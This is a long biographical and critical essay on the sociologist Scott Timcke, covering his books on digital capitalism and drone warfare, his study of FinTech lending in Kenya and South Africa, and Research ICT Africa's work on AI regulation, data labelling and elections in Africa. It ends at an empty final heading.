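# Scott Timcke: career, books and views on AI in Africa

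## Training, university posts and the move to Research ICT Africa

Scott Timcke is a sociologist and political economist who studies how digital technology affects race, class and democracy. He trained in South Africa and Canada, taught at a university in Trinidad, and later joined Research ICT Africa (RIA), a digital policy think tank in Cape Town. He has written three books, and much of his recent writing is about artificial intelligence (AI) in African countries.

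Timcke asks who owns AI systems, who profits from them and who bears the costs. Debates on AI governance often focus instead on what the systems can do and how people might control them. African governments are drafting AI strategies while many of them depend on imported models and foreign data centres, so Timcke's questions are practical ones for them.

His job description has changed over the years. A contributor profile from around 2021, The Elephant's *Scott Timcke*, describes him as a comparative historical sociologist, someone who compares how large social changes unfolded in different places and periods. Research ICT Africa lists him as a political economist, someone who studies how power, ownership and institutions shape who produces, profits and decides. By July 2026 he was signing himself a political theorist. The labels don't matter much, because in all of this work he takes a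 new technology, looks for the older economic arrangement it resembles, and asks who benefited from that arrangement.

### South Africa, Canada and Trinidad

In an interview with the Leeds University Centre for African Studies, *African Knowledges and Contemporary FinTech in Africa*, Timcke said he first studied African politics at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. He then took a PhD at Simon Fraser University in Canada because he wanted to pursue science and technology studies, which examines how societies and technologies shape each other.

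From 2016 to 2019 he was a lecturer in communication studies at the St Augustine campus of the University of the West Indies, in Trinidad and Tobago. The dates come from a curriculum vitae in the Center for Advanced Internet Studies' *Dr. Scott Timcke*. Research ICT Africa says the post was tenure-track. His first book came out in 2017.

Two shorter works on the Caribbean came out after he left the post. One is a 32-page article, "What Does the American Version of the Race-Class Question Mean for The Caribbean?", published in the journal *Social and Economic Studies* in 2022. The race-class question is an old dispute over whether racial hierarchy grows out of class relations or has causes of its own. Scholars in the United States have mostly argued it with a white majority and a Black minority in view. Their answers may not apply to Trinidad, where the two largest groups descend from enslaved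 Africans and from indentured Indian labourers, and neither forms a majority.

The other work is a chapter he wrote with the anthropologist Shelene Gomes, "The Decolonial Ends of Caribbean Ethnography". It appeared in 2021 in a volume edited by Rhoda Reddock and Encarnación Gutiérrez-Rodríguez on Europe, the Caribbean and what they call entangled inequalities. Ethnography, which is research by close and prolonged observation of how people live, developed alongside colonial rule. Decolonial scholars ask what purposes it should serve now that formal colonial rule has ended.

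Both pieces are about how well ideas and methods from elsewhere suit the Caribbean. In his next project, he instead applied an African head of state's idea to present-day technology companies.

### The FinTech study

In 2020 Timcke became a research associate of the Centre for Social Change at the University of Johannesburg. In 2021, while holding that position, he won a virtual fellowship from the Leeds University Centre for African Studies and the Leeds Arts and Humanities Research Institute. His subject was FinTech, or digital financial services such as mobile money, app-based banks and automated lending.

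He worked with two Leeds academics, Chris Paterson of the School of Media and Communication and Jörg Wiegratz of the Centre for Global Development. According to the University of Leeds' *Virtual Research Fellowship to work on African Knowledges of FinTech*, the three meant to assess the political character of platforms that lend money and report on borrowers in Kenya and South Africa. They hoped that regulators and firms would use the results to avoid repeating recent mistakes. The three also wrote an essay on what Timcke calls the securitisation of capitalist rule in Africa. In political studies, securitisation usually means handling a political matter as a security threat, not bundling loans into bonds.

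In his project abstract in the Leeds University Centre for African Studies' *Dr Scott Timcke*, Timcke notes that development agencies, philanthropists and multinational companies expect FinTech to bring Africans into the global economy. He cites the World Bank's 2008 report *Finance for All* as an early sign of this expectation. The reasoning is that many people have no bank account and banks find it too costly to serve them, but phones can reach them cheaply. Connecting more people would therefore let more people save, pay and borrow.

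Timcke calls inclusion "vital" and the goals "laudable", but he has two doubts about the terms on which people are to be included.

In the interview, Timcke complains that promoters of connectivity, including the World Economic Forum and Meta, concentrate on building infrastructure that creates markets and customers, then expect those markets to close the gap between rich and poor countries. He accepts the theory of uneven and combined development, which holds that some places are poor because others are rich. If so, connecting a poor place more tightly to a rich one might not help it, because wealth may leave through that connection. Timcke calls this drainage, referring to imperial powers' looting of African resources and exploitation of African labour. He thinks it continues in digital form.

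The other part of the argument concerns credit. In a typical phone loan, a market trader in Nairobi who wants to restock applies through an app. Software estimates the risk from records of her past behaviour and sets a limit and a price within moments. If she repays, the lender earns the fee and learns something about her that it can use to offer the next loan. If she misses a payment, the lender may report her to a credit bureau, where other lenders can see the missed payment. The trader gains some stock, while the lender gains income and information, and part of that income goes abroad if its shareholders live there.

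Repeated across a few million borrowers, this might produce what Timcke calls a "digital-creditor-debtor-divide", a lasting split between those who lend and hold the data and those who borrow and supply it. He sees the indebtedness as partly designed, with consumer platforms encouraging it "through their code and review of analytics". He considers these platforms part of algorithmic capitalism, his term for an economy in which firms profit by collecting data and using it to automate decisions.

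Timcke chose two cases, M-Pesa and TymeBank. M-Pesa is the long-established mobile money service of Safaricom, a Kenyan telephone company. TymeBank is a South African neobank, a bank that deals with its customers mainly through digital channels. The pairing is sensible because the two firms began in different industries and work under different regulators. If the same pattern of debt turned up around both, one could reasonably blame the business model rather than the peculiarities of one company or country. However, Timcke did not report separate results for the two when he described his findings in the interview. He said that both work within the parameters of neoliberalism, by which scholars usually mean a preference for markets over public provision. This describes the setting the firms share but does not show what happened to their customers.

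Kwame Nkrumah, who led Ghana to independence in 1957, used the word neocolonialism for outside economic control over a formally independent state. Timcke's central argument is that this critique remains extremely relevant to algorithmic capitalism in Africa, even though technology has changed since Nkrumah wrote. A theory of empire based only on conquest wouldn't apply here, because no foreign army forces anyone to open a mobile wallet, but Nkrumah's was meant for countries that already had formal independence. Timcke also thinks that recent African studies, though inventive, could gain from rereading its classics, since readers who know the older forms of imperialism can better tell what is new in the present one.

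The project produced two papers that he submitted to academic journals, along with essays for the website of the *Review of African Political Economy* and the magazine *Africa Is a Country*. He then continued this work in Germany as a resident fellow of the Center for Advanced Internet Studies from April to October 2022. The abstract for that fellowship repeats the Leeds one nearly word for word. In it, Timcke still aims to find out whether a divide between creditors and debtors may arise, and what national and international rules might prevent it. The divide is therefore best read as a hypothesis that he had good reasons to take seriously but had not yet shown to be true.

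### The case for mobile money

The best-known evidence on the other side is "The long-run poverty and gender impacts of mobile money", which the economists Tavneet Suri and William Jack published in *Science* in 2016. M-Pesa agents, the shopkeepers who turn cash into phone credit and back, had spread unevenly, so Suri and Jack could compare households that gained easy access to the service with households that did not. They estimated that access had lifted 194,000 Kenyan households, about 2 per cent of the total, out of poverty. The gains were larger in households headed by women, and many women moved from farming into business.

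That result is serious evidence against any blanket claim that FinTech drains money from the poor. Broader figures are weaker evidence. The German Institute for Global and Area Studies cites an estimate by GSMA, the trade body of mobile network operators, that mobile technologies and services generated 8 per cent of sub-Saharan Africa's economic output in 2021. The institute regards this as probably only a rough approximation. The estimate also covers all uses of phones, not just FinTech, and does not show who received the money.

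Timcke did not discuss the poverty research in the interview, so any reply has to be inferred from what he did argue. The most promising reply is that Suri and Jack studied access to a service for sending and storing money, while he worries about borrowing. Both sides can be right, because a family may well be better off when a cousin can send cash after a bad harvest, yet may be worse off after its third app loan. Finding out how often this happens would require following borrowers over several years and recording what they paid, how often they defaulted and where the interest went.

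Other scholars who share his concerns have asked for a less sweeping theory. One example is *Fintech 'frontiers' and the platformed motorcycle*, an article on motorcycle taxis and digital finance in African cities. It accepts that coloniality (the persistence of colonial patterns after colonial rule) helps explain the spread of FinTech, but treats coloniality as one of several entangled ways in which the industry creates value as the continent urbanises. This seems a fair correction, because a theory that explains every loan by neocolonialism cannot explain why only some loans do harm.

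### Research ICT Africa

Timcke next joined Research ICT Africa, a not-for-profit organisation that works on the kind of regulatory questions his abstracts had ended with. It has studied digital policy for about two decades, and its stated vision is digital equality and "data justice" in Africa. It gathers data, trains regulators, and teaches postgraduates through the University of Cape Town. It has advised the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa, and has done commissioned work for the World Bank, the African Development Bank and several United Nations agencies. Its donors include the Canadian and Swedish development agencies and the Open Society Foundation.

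RIA's funders also include the Gates Foundation, whose *Research ICT Africa* (2021) records a commitment of $2,999,490 over 62 months, from October 2021, for research and surveys on digital inclusion and inequality with a major focus on gender. The foundation files the grant partly under "Inclusive Financial Systems". This is somewhat ironic, since Timcke had named philanthropists among those who expect FinTech to deliver inclusion. But the grant predates his earliest dated work at RIA, and it pays for a kind of survey research that a critic of FinTech should welcome.

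Timcke's biography at Research ICT Africa does not give the date he joined. The curriculum vitae for his 2022 German fellowship lists no post there. By 25 September 2024 he was writing for the organisation, whose *News* carries an item of that date by him and Zara Schroeder on a partnership to combat information disorder (false or misleading content, whether or not anyone spreads it on purpose) in the Global South. He probably joined between the two.

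Tech Policy Press' *Scott Timcke*, as of December 2025, lists his role as senior research associate, leading one project on information disorders and another on AI risk and cybersecurity. In January 2025 he and Nawal Omar announced the publication of a privacy and security study of the voter app of South Africa's electoral commission. The study appeared in the *African Journal of Information and Communication*, on whose editorial board he sits. The day after the announcement, Research ICT Africa (2025) named Pria Chetty, a specialist in technology law and digital policy, to succeed its founding director, Alison Gillwald. Timcke is also an affiliate of the Center for Information, Technology, and Public Life, a research centre at the University of North Carolina. Both Tech Policy Press and Research ICT Africa list this affiliation without a starting date.

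It is unclear whether he still works at RIA in late 2026. The last firmly dated notice giving him a title there is from October 2025, when Benton (2025), in *ACEPS*, invited colleagues at the University of Johannesburg to a talk by a "Senior Researcher" at the think tank. An undated profile, Daily Maverick's *Scott Timcke*, still listed him as a senior research associate in July 2026. By then, however, the University of Cape Town's *Dr Scott Timcke* described him as someone who "has held appointments" at RIA. None of the news items Research ICT Africa posted between May and October 2026 is under his name.

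This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The Cape Town wording also covers his Johannesburg position, but RIA's biography of him, still online that July, lists that position as current. Many researchers also go six months without writing a news item for their employer. Still, it seems more likely than not that he left, or at least stepped back, after the end of 2025.

### The EthicsLab

An earlier version of the University of Cape Town's page *Dr Scott Timcke*, from April 2026, lists him as a visiting research fellow at the EthicsLab, working on a book manuscript about AI and democracy. The lab studies the ethics of new health technologies from African perspectives. According to *Shaping the future of technology ethics from Africa* (Nyamnjoh, 2025), it offers residencies, retreats and small grants to scholars, artists and practitioners, with money from Wellcome, the British health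 research charity.

In July 2026 Timcke and Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh, a senior research officer at the lab, published *The stories shaping Africa's AI future*, an essay in Africa Is Country on how people talk about AI on the continent. They distinguish eight frames, or ways of picturing Africa and AI together, and ask what each one reveals and hides. The promise Timcke had met in FinTech recurs among them. In one frame, AI lets Africa leap over traditional industrialisation; in another, the continent is a market that needs common rules so that investment can flow. Timcke and Nyamnjoh object that talk of leaping ahead hides debt and uneven ownership, and that common rules can favour some firms over others.

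More surprisingly, the two authors criticise the anti-colonial frame, in which AI is a system for extracting data, minerals and cheap labour, even though it is close to Timcke's own position of 2021. They credit it with making it harder to believe that Africa's main problem is late arrival. But they warn that it can "flatten internal differentiation" and "externalize agency too completely", so that it misses how Africans bargain with a technology and put it to their own uses. They do not mention mobile money, but the warning applies well there, since a theory of extraction explains little about the Kenyan women who used M-Pesa to leave farming and start a business.

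## Three books on technology, war and economic power

Timcke's first two books are about the United States, although he wrote most of the first in the Global South and signed off the second at Kempton Park, near Johannesburg. Scholars in rich countries have long studied poor ones, and in *Capital, State, Empire* (2017), Timcke wanted the South to start "writing back" about the United States, where he thinks much of the world's oppression begins. He grew up in South Africa as apartheid was ending, and recalls a constant awareness there of how resource extraction, foreign trade and the security forces shaped people's lives.

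### Capital, State, Empire

In the first book, Timcke mainly argues that American power, at home and abroad, serves to enrich those who own capital, and that digital technology extends the reach of that power.

Timcke starts from Marx's idea that capital is a relation between people. Owners decide what gets made and sold, and they keep the surplus their workers produce. They also have to keep expanding. When growth stalls, as it did in 2008, they look for new things to sell, press workers harder or take resources from someone else. People tend to resist this, and the state matters because it commands the army and the police.

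Following the political theorist Bob Jessop, Timcke accepts that the American state's agencies disagree with one another and that their conduct can't be deduced from the interests of business owners. At the centre of the state, though, he places a "security state" of officials who aim to keep their own power. In his view, other agencies may do much as they please so long as they don't obstruct these officials.

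This is a little too convenient, because an agency that helps business confirms the theory and one that hinders business falls under the exception. When he sets out the theory, Timcke names nothing the American state could do that would count against it.

The arrangement needs no colonies abroad. Elites in other countries accept subordination in foreign affairs in return for security at home. "Digital coercion" is Timcke's term for the ways digital technology helps the United States to rule, and he sees it most clearly in warfare. The historian Russell Weigley had described an "American way of war" in which the country drafted huge armies and wore its enemies down with its industrial output. Nuclear weapons made that too dangerous against a nuclear-armed rival. Timcke argues that the United States turned instead to long conflicts abroad, worldwide surveillance, repression of vulnerable people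 at home, automated attempts to prevent dissent, and as little democratic oversight as possible.

The economic half of the argument concerns what he calls digital capitalism. Amazon, Apple, Google and similar firms earn part of their money as rent, because intellectual property law lets them control a product even after they have sold it. They also try to minimise their costs, including tax and labour. In 2011 Google avoided about $2 billion in tax by moving $9.8 billion of revenue into a Bermuda shell company. Two-thirds of Apple's roughly 50,000 US employees worked in its shops, for around $25,000 a year. Firms also hire contractors for one project at a time, which leaves the worker with the risk of a slack month. Dispersed workers find it harder to strike because they have no single workplace where they can meet and stop production. Timcke expects all this to get worse and ends the book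 by forecasting more unfree labour.

### From artillery tables to drone strikes

His third chapter shows how the military and economic halves are supposed to join. It begins, unexpectedly, with the guns of the First World War. Before a battery could fire in support of an infantry attack, staff at headquarters had to work out distance, elevation, charge, weather and the position of their own troops. This took between 15 minutes and an hour, by which time the infantry might have walked into the target. After the war the US Army set about removing the delay. It gave radios to small units, had mathematicians calculate firing data in advance, and surveyed parts of Europe to make better maps. American guns could then answer a call faster than those of other armies. (Timcke also credits the ENIAC computer, but its engineers finished it only after the Second World War had ended.)

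Timcke takes from this his premise that an army that measures and calculates better can use force faster and over a wider area. The next step is to go from measuring ground to measuring people. During the Cold War, federal agencies paid for most university research in the United States, including studies of how broadcasts and newspapers change what people believe. In 2006 the US Army began sending social scientists to Iraq and Afghanistan with its combat brigades, in a programme called the Human Terrain System. It cost $725 million before the army closed it in 2014. Many of the staff could not speak the local languages well enough, and commanders found them of little use. The army then turned to location data and algorithms, which Timcke sees as returning calculation to headquarters.

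Timcke then discusses drone "signature strikes", in which the attacker doesn't know who the targets are, only that their behaviour fits a pattern associated with terrorism. He cites a count of 161 drone strikes in 2009 and 2010 that killed 1,029 people, with one high-value target for every 147 deaths, or about seven in total. He takes the ratio as a sign of indiscriminate killing, which is plausible, though the other thousand or so dead include ordinary fighters as well as civilians.

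Patterns require data, so the chapter turns to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the American government. In August 2011 one of its programmes collected nearly two billion phone records a day. These were metadata, which show who called whom and when but not what they said. Michael Hayden, a former head of the agency, has said that "we kill people based on metadata". Private companies supply some of the data. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) paid the telephone company AT&T about $10 million to search the company's records, and government agencies buy files from data brokers, one of which held an average of 1,500 pieces of information on each consumer. Timcke concludes that commercial data collection and state violence have become a single system, which the United States can use against its own citizens as easily as against foreigners.

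The link between firms and spies is well supported, but the treatment of drones is weaker. Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, had said that drones make it easier to limit civilian deaths than bombs dropped from aeroplanes. Timcke replies with a study by Amelia Mae Wolf and Micah Zenko, who found that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia caused 35 times more civilian deaths than strikes by manned aircraft in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan. But the strikes differed in place as well as weapon, so the comparison can't show which made the difference. Timcke takes a better argument from the writer Michael Ignatieff, one that would raise a serious worry even if Gates were right about every strike. A weapon that puts no pilot at risk makes it politically easier to start killing, so even a very precise weapon might lead to more deaths.

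The larger problem is the chapter's treatment of capital. Timcke conjectures early on that better tracking reorganises coercive power in a way that can widen social divisions, but he then writes a great deal about lost privacy and secret killing and rather little about social divisions. He also doesn't show that profit drives the surveillance. Ten million dollars is very little for a company with annual revenue above $100 billion, and fear of another attack like the one in September 2001 would explain the NSA's growth about as well. To his credit, he admits in the introduction that a short book can't prove its propositions conclusively, and he invites others to test and prune them.

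Marc Kosciejew, in *Book Review*, called the first chapter the strongest but thought the six chapters so loosely connected that they read like separate articles. Sibo Chen (2018), in *Scott Timcke, Capital, State, Empire*, admired the range of research Timcke brought together but complained that chapters 3 to 5 discuss digital coercion only occasionally. This criticism is hard to accept for chapter 3, which is mostly about drones and data. It is fairer for chapter 4, on American policing, and chapter 5, on trade and military bases. Timcke doesn't mention digital technology when he outlines those two chapters in his introduction.

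Chen also found the theory too full of jargon for newcomers, and readers unfamiliar with Marx will probably agree when they read the first chapter. Kosciejew noticed many small grammatical errors, which he thought distracting but harmless. The book also contains a few factual errors. Besides the mistake about ENIAC, Timcke swaps the first names of the business scholars Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. These errors don't affect the argument, but they are a reason to check the book's figures before citing them.

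Timcke later applied the argument to West Africa in *Machine wars* (Africa Is a Country, 2021). He describes Niger as a test bed for American drones that combine several streams of data, and suggests that weak oversight made it a convenient one. The testing ended in 2024, when Niger's military government expelled American forces from their drone base, according to Inkstick's *The Dangerous Consequences of Trump's Deadly Strikes in Africa*.

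### Algorithms and the End of Politics

In *Algorithms and the End of Politics* (2021), Timcke shifted his attention from soldiers and spies to platforms and data. Force was the main instrument of rule in his first book, but in this one people mostly go along with an arrangement that has come to look like common sense.

The "politics" in the title means argument over what Timcke calls the social question: how a society should organise its economy and institutions, and who should hold power in them. He argues that "datafication", the conversion of human activities into data for computers to process, replaces this question with social problems, which are narrower and which experts can measure and manage without changing the existing order.

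Suppose a city has 1,000 flats to let and 10,000 families who need one, and it buys software to rank the families. Officials and academics can then argue for years about whether the ranking is accurate and whether it treats Black applicants fairly. Both questions are worth asking, but people occupied with them aren't asking why the city has only 1,000 flats. Timcke fears that the more decisions software makes, the harder it becomes to raise questions like this one. He grants that debate may continue, but fears that people will lose the ability to act on any answer that conflicts with private property and profit. This loss is what he means by the end of politics.

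Timcke argues that the ruling class benefits, by which he means the people who own productive property and take the surplus from those who work for them. Facebook's users write and read posts and generate data without pay, and Facebook sells advertisers access to those users. It has also drawn advertising money away from newspapers. Billionaires have bought news organisations, and they also fund elections. Timcke cites an estimate that the richest 0.01 per cent of Americans gave $2.3 billion of the $6.5 billion spent on the 2016 campaigns. In a later chapter he argues that media controlled by threatened billionaires helped Joe Biden defeat the socialist Bernie Sanders for the 2020 Democratic nomination.

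The campaign money is good evidence of class power but weak evidence about algorithms, since rich people were paying for American elections long before Facebook. Timcke can also be too quick to dismiss rival explanations. He rejects the idea that sexism helped to defeat Hillary Clinton in 2016, arguing that she had received more votes than anyone in American history. But Barack Obama won about 69.5 million votes in 2008, and she won about 65.9 million. Even a record total wouldn't rule out sexism, which could still have cost her votes in the states that decided the result.

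### The heat map and the patent

The examples in the first chapter are closer to the book's subject. In 2017 the fitness company Strava published a world map of 700 million activities by its users over two years. Researchers soon found secret military bases on it. One soldier's run reveals little, but hundreds of runs around the same patch of desert trace the perimeter of a camp. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci concluded that individual consent can't protect privacy, since what each person reveals depends on what everyone else reveals. She wanted strict rules on how companies collect, store and sell data.

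Timcke agrees with her about consent but thinks she stops too early. He argues that as long as the law treats data as private property, companies will use it to profit at other people's expense, and better settings or code audits won't change that. His example is a patent application in which Facebook described a way to sort its users by class. A bank could use such a tool to show working-class people advertisements for high-interest loans. Facebook holds more than a decade of data, so the software might even mark someone as a likely customer because of their parents' credit history. Poor borrowers would then see the expensive loans and miss the fair ones, and in the United States a disproportionate number of those borrowers would be Black.

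The two examples don't support the argument equally. Strava's map shows that privacy is collective, which was Tufekci's point, but a public health agency with no interest in profit could have published the same map and exposed the same bases. The patent does concern class, but it is only an application, and companies file many that they never use. Timcke writes about what the tool would "probably" do and doesn't identify a borrower it harmed.

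Better evidence was available from March 2019, when Facebook settled lawsuits with the National Fair Housing Alliance, the American Civil Liberties Union and others, and agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit offers by age, gender or postcode. The settlement supports Timcke's suspicion that discriminatory targeting was a real danger. It fits his wider thesis less well, because campaigners won it through the existing courts, under existing law, and it left Facebook's ownership of the data unchanged. He could reply that Facebook went on selling targeted advertising, and that the lawsuits made the business fairer but did not challenge its existence.

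Timcke also overstates the law when he says it compels corporations to extract profits. American directors have wide discretion, and the Supreme Court noted in 2014 that corporate law does not require firms to pursue profit at the expense of everything else. His argument can still hold, since competitors and shareholders might exert much the same pressure without any legal duty.

Juan M. del Nido, reviewing the book for the London School of Economics, thought its argument timely and original and singled out these pages for praise. He was less happy with the title, because algorithms are absent from most of the book. The chapters on billionaires and the Democratic primaries support this criticism. He also wanted Timcke to engage more with existing research. Timcke says he won't survey it, so readers can't easily tell which of his claims are new.

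Another complaint is that important terms, including "unfreedom" and "progressive neoliberal", are vague. Timcke partly defines "unfreedom", saying that people are unfree when the pursuit of profit stops them from developing their capacities as they see fit. But "progressive neoliberal" is too vague, because he applies it to the historian Timothy Snyder, the international relations scholar John Ikenberry and the novelist Salman Rushdie, who have little in common except that none of them blames capitalism as much as Timcke thinks they should.

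Del Nido is unfair on one point, when he takes Timcke to be working out how the Democratic Party might win back the nearly 1,000 seats it lost under Obama. Timcke mentions the seats to mock the party's strategy, and a page later he warns that merely beating Trump at the ballot box would restore the conditions that produced him.

Katrina Matheson's review, *Timcke Scott (2021) Algorithms and the End of Politics*, contains the most damaging objection. Matheson values the book's attention to class but finds it closer to a manifesto than a study, without the detailed cases that readers expect from work on algorithmic harm. Matheson suggests that Timcke would have done better to examine predictive policing or the automated screening of welfare claimants. The objection seems right. Timcke might answer that his aim is to develop concepts, which he considers more important than descriptive accuracy.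 But only cases can establish his central claim, that a ruling class has captured computing power and uses it for its own ends, because it is about what particular people have done.

Matheson also cites a new union at an Amazon warehouse in New York as a sign that Timcke was right about labour. The union fits the first book even better than the second, because Timcke argued in the first that workers organise most easily when they share a workplace. In the 2017 book he looked to movements such as the Movement for Black Lives for the best challenge to American power, and in the 2021 book to a revived socialist politics. The two positions are closer than they look, because he admired the Movement for Black Lives for refusing to stop at a single identity.

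### The Political Economy of Fortune and Misfortune

Timcke's third book, *The Political Economy of Fortune and Misfortune* (2023), moves further from technology. According to the publisher's description, he examines how institutions amplify good and bad luck and so widen inequality. He argues that luck greatly affects how well people live, but that a society can change its effects. For instance, two children born with the same illness may grow up to very different lives because only one has access to a public hospital.

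Some philosophers hold that justice requires society to compensate people for bad luck they did nothing to bring about. Elizabeth Anderson, a prominent critic of this view, argues that equality is mainly about ending oppression and letting people deal with one another as equals. The publisher's description emphasizes exploitation, which suggests that Timcke's sympathies are closer to Anderson's, but it is too short to be sure.

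The connection with the earlier work is clearer. Timcke complains that debates about inequality focus on the accuracy of data and models and so miss exploitation, which is the distinction between social problems and the social question in different terms. He had already made this complaint against econometrics in 2021. CAIS's *The Political Economy of Fortune and Misfortune* (2023), a notice from the German centre where he had been a fellow, describes the subject as the role of luck in redistributive justice under 21st-century capitalism, a much broader subject than American drones and platforms.

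## AI, inequality and democracy in Africa

At Research ICT Africa, Timcke led seminars in which his colleagues read political economy. The seminars led to *The Political Economy of African AI*, a primer for policy researchers that he finished in May 2024 with Makumbirofa, Andrew Rens, Nawal Omar and Hanani Hlomani. They argue that AI is neither politically neutral nor a cure for poverty. Investors decide which AI products to develop, where to sell them and on what terms, while African countries rely on imported systems and have little say. Companies also treat data as private property. The five think governments could change this, since one person's use of a dataset leaves just as much for everyone else.

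One of their examples is much older than the current AI boom. VeriSign, an American company, bought the South African internet security firm Thawte for $575 million. They argue that South Africa lost both the company and the skills that other local firms might have learned from it. Control of the technology did move to California, but their account is incomplete because Thawte's founder, Mark Shuttleworth, put some of the money into a venture capital firm and a charitable foundation in South Africa.

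In the foreword, Alison Gillwald, then the think tank's executive director, describes a "digital inequality paradox". She argues that as more people come online, digital inequality widens, and economic inequality with it. Suppose 100 people in a town of 1,000 have internet access, and a few years later 900 do. The gap in access has nearly closed, but if 880 of those 900 can afford only a little messaging, while the other 20 use the internet to run businesses that sell abroad, the income gap may be larger than before.

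Gillwald gives no figures for this in the foreword. The paradox doesn't imply that going online makes anyone poorer, since the 880 may each be slightly better off. Whether that should count as a failure depends on whether one cares more about the gap or about the people at the bottom.

### Four questions about data labelling

Henry Bernstein, a scholar of agrarian change, asks four questions about any economic arrangement: who owns the property, who does the work, who receives the proceeds, and how the recipients use them. Timcke and colleagues recommend that researchers start with these questions when they design a study. They don't apply all four to a single case, but data labelling would be a good one to try.

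A worker in Nairobi might draw boxes around pedestrians in street photographs so that a carmaker abroad can train a driving system. A contractor recruits her and checks her work, and engineers elsewhere train the model. She may own her laptop, but the carmaker owns the photographs, the finished labels and the model. In an August 2025 opinion piece for the Daily Maverick, Timcke put the pay for labelling images at $1 to $3 an hour, which comes to $2,000 to $6,000 for a year of 2,000 hours. She spends her pay on rent and food, while the carmaker can use her labels for years and invest any profits in the next system. How each side uses what it gets therefore explains how the gap in ownership could keep growing even if her wage rose.

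There is good evidence that little of the money reaches the workers. In a 2023 investigation for Time, which the primer cites, Billy Perrigo found that OpenAI had agreed to pay the contractor Sama $12.50 an hour for Kenyan workers to label violent and abusive text. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors.

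Bernstein's list leaves out what the worker would otherwise earn, which an economist would probably ask about first. Perrigo reported that the minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour, so labelling paid roughly the same as some office work. A campaign that drove the contracts away could therefore leave the workers worse off, while one that won them higher pay, or a share in the data they produce, would not. The similar pay does not justify exposing people to traumatic material without proper support.

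Timcke and colleagues advise researchers to look past what any one AI system can do and study the relationships around it. Another weakness of this method is that those relationships depend partly on what the systems can do. Labellers can bargain only while companies need them, so they would lose that power if a model could label photographs well enough by itself, even if ownership did not change.

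### Four kinds of regulation

The primer's chapter on regulation draws on an essay Timcke published the same month. China has regulated algorithms one use at a time, with rules for recommendation systems in 2021, deepfakes in 2022 and generative AI in 2023. Timcke and colleagues think its main aim is to keep the state in control of information. The European Union chose a single law for all sectors. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses such as social scoring, and requires an assessment of high-risk products, such as recruitment software, before sale. In the United States, the president leads on AI policy, so it changes from one administration to the next.

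African governments had mostly produced non-binding documents, and no African country had a law specifically on AI. An African Union working group on AI, set up in 2019, had delivered nothing when the five were writing, though the Union endorsed a continental strategy later in 2024. But by October 2023, 35 of 55 countries had data protection laws that covered automated decisions, so there was some existing law to build on.

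The chapter wrongly credits Barack Obama's administration with a committee on AI that began in June 2018, when Donald Trump was president. It also describes the European law as proposed in 2021, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's turnover, while the final version allows up to 7 per cent.

They ask whether each model mainly protects the interests of whoever proposed it, and they don't pick one for Africa to copy. Copyright is a good example of why copying is hard. A rule against training AI on books and pictures without permission might protect the large American companies it was meant to restrain, even though it would seem fair to African writers and artists. Those companies can afford to pay for licences or risk a lawsuit, and a small African developer can't.

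The five make many requests of African policy researchers. They want studies of how an AI strategy changes the work inside an organisation, rather than whether it has one. They want non-binding guidelines to lead to enforceable law, and regulation to cover people's share in the value of data as well as their privacy. They also call for Africans to help set international standards, and for a transfer of money from the Global North to the Global South. The transfer is by far the largest request and the least developed, because they name no sum or mechanism. Their suggestion that researchers study how to tax technology companies is a better place to start, because governments already know how to collect taxes.

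### Elections before algorithms

In an essay on AI and democracy for the blog Transforming Society, Timcke (2023) started from the claim that democracy is always under strain because property owners are usually a minority and fear that the majority will vote to take their property. He thought talk of AI ending poverty and disease adds to the strain by crowding out political argument. He had said much the same of datafication in his second book. His complaint that enthusiasts overstated how fast AI was progressing has held up poorly, but his point that a capable machine doesn't bring development by itself has held up much better.

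In February 2024, Timcke and Hanani Hlomani, a researcher on data regulation, completed a 70-page study, *AI and the Future of Democracy in Africa*. They reported that AI was "not yet a primary threat" to the integrity of democratic processes but could soon become one. Judging from earlier technologies, they expected AI to rearrange existing political structures rather than overturn them. They quoted a Kenyan slogan, "Vitu Kwa Ground", which means roughly that things are different on the ground; for example, a candidate who is very popular online may still lose to one with better local organisers.

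They also feared that rich parties might buy AI tools for targeting voters that poor parties can't afford, and that governments might use AI against their opponents, as they say Uganda's government was already doing with facial recognition. *Decoding the ballot*, a summary of the study from Research ICT Africa, recommends that civil society groups be able to audit the algorithms and examine the data used in elections.

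In 2017 Kenya's Supreme Court annulled the presidential election, partly because the electoral commission had not given court-appointed experts the access to its servers that the judges had ordered. If a commission can withhold the records of an ordinary results system, it can presumably withhold those of an AI system, which would be harder to check even with full access.

Timcke's most interesting proposal is to make elections less winner-take-all, perhaps by moving power to lower levels of government. He suggested this in a talk at the University of Florida in April 2024, which he wrote up in Research ICT Africa's *Africa, AI and the need to go beyond token democracy*. A party that can lose the presidency and still run several provinces has less reason to cheat, with AI or by other means. But Kenya's 2010 constitution had already given money and powers to 47 counties when the 2017 election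 dispute happened, so the reform may reduce the temptation to cheat without removing it.

Timcke took the argument further in a May 2025 policy brief, *Focus on the democratic fundamentals*. He maintains that AI can't make up for authoritarian rule, weak oversight or foreign control of platforms, and that political reform should come first. Martin Acheampong of the German Institute for Global and Area Studies reached much the same view of election technology in general, warning that digital systems without transparency may simply provide new tools for manipulation.

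The best evidence against a strict rule that reform must come first is from Uganda. Before the 2011 election, the political scientists Michael Callen, Clark Gibson, Danielle Jung and James Long sent letters to officials at randomly chosen polling stations, warning that someone would photograph the tally sheets with a smartphone and compare them with the official results. At those stations, more officials posted their tallies, as the law required, and the incumbent president's share of the vote fell. The technology helped even though the government had not reformed. But President Museveni still won easily, and the tool worked by letting outsiders check on officials. Timcke has most reason to fear a different kind of tool, AI systems that officials themselves control.

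Some electoral commissions are adopting AI before the reforms are made. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, surveyed commissions in Africa, Asia-Pacific and the Balkans. Some reported already using AI to inform voters in several languages, confirm their identity and manage results. Southern Africa's commissions made AI the theme of their annual conference in Eswatini in December 2025, according to International IDEA's *Report of the Regional Roundtable, Artificial Intelligence in Electoral Processes* (2026). Timcke's advice would be more useful to them if it separated uses that can wait, such as software that decides who may vote, from those that do little harm, such as a chatbot that explains in Zulu where to vote.

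### Chatbots and newsrooms

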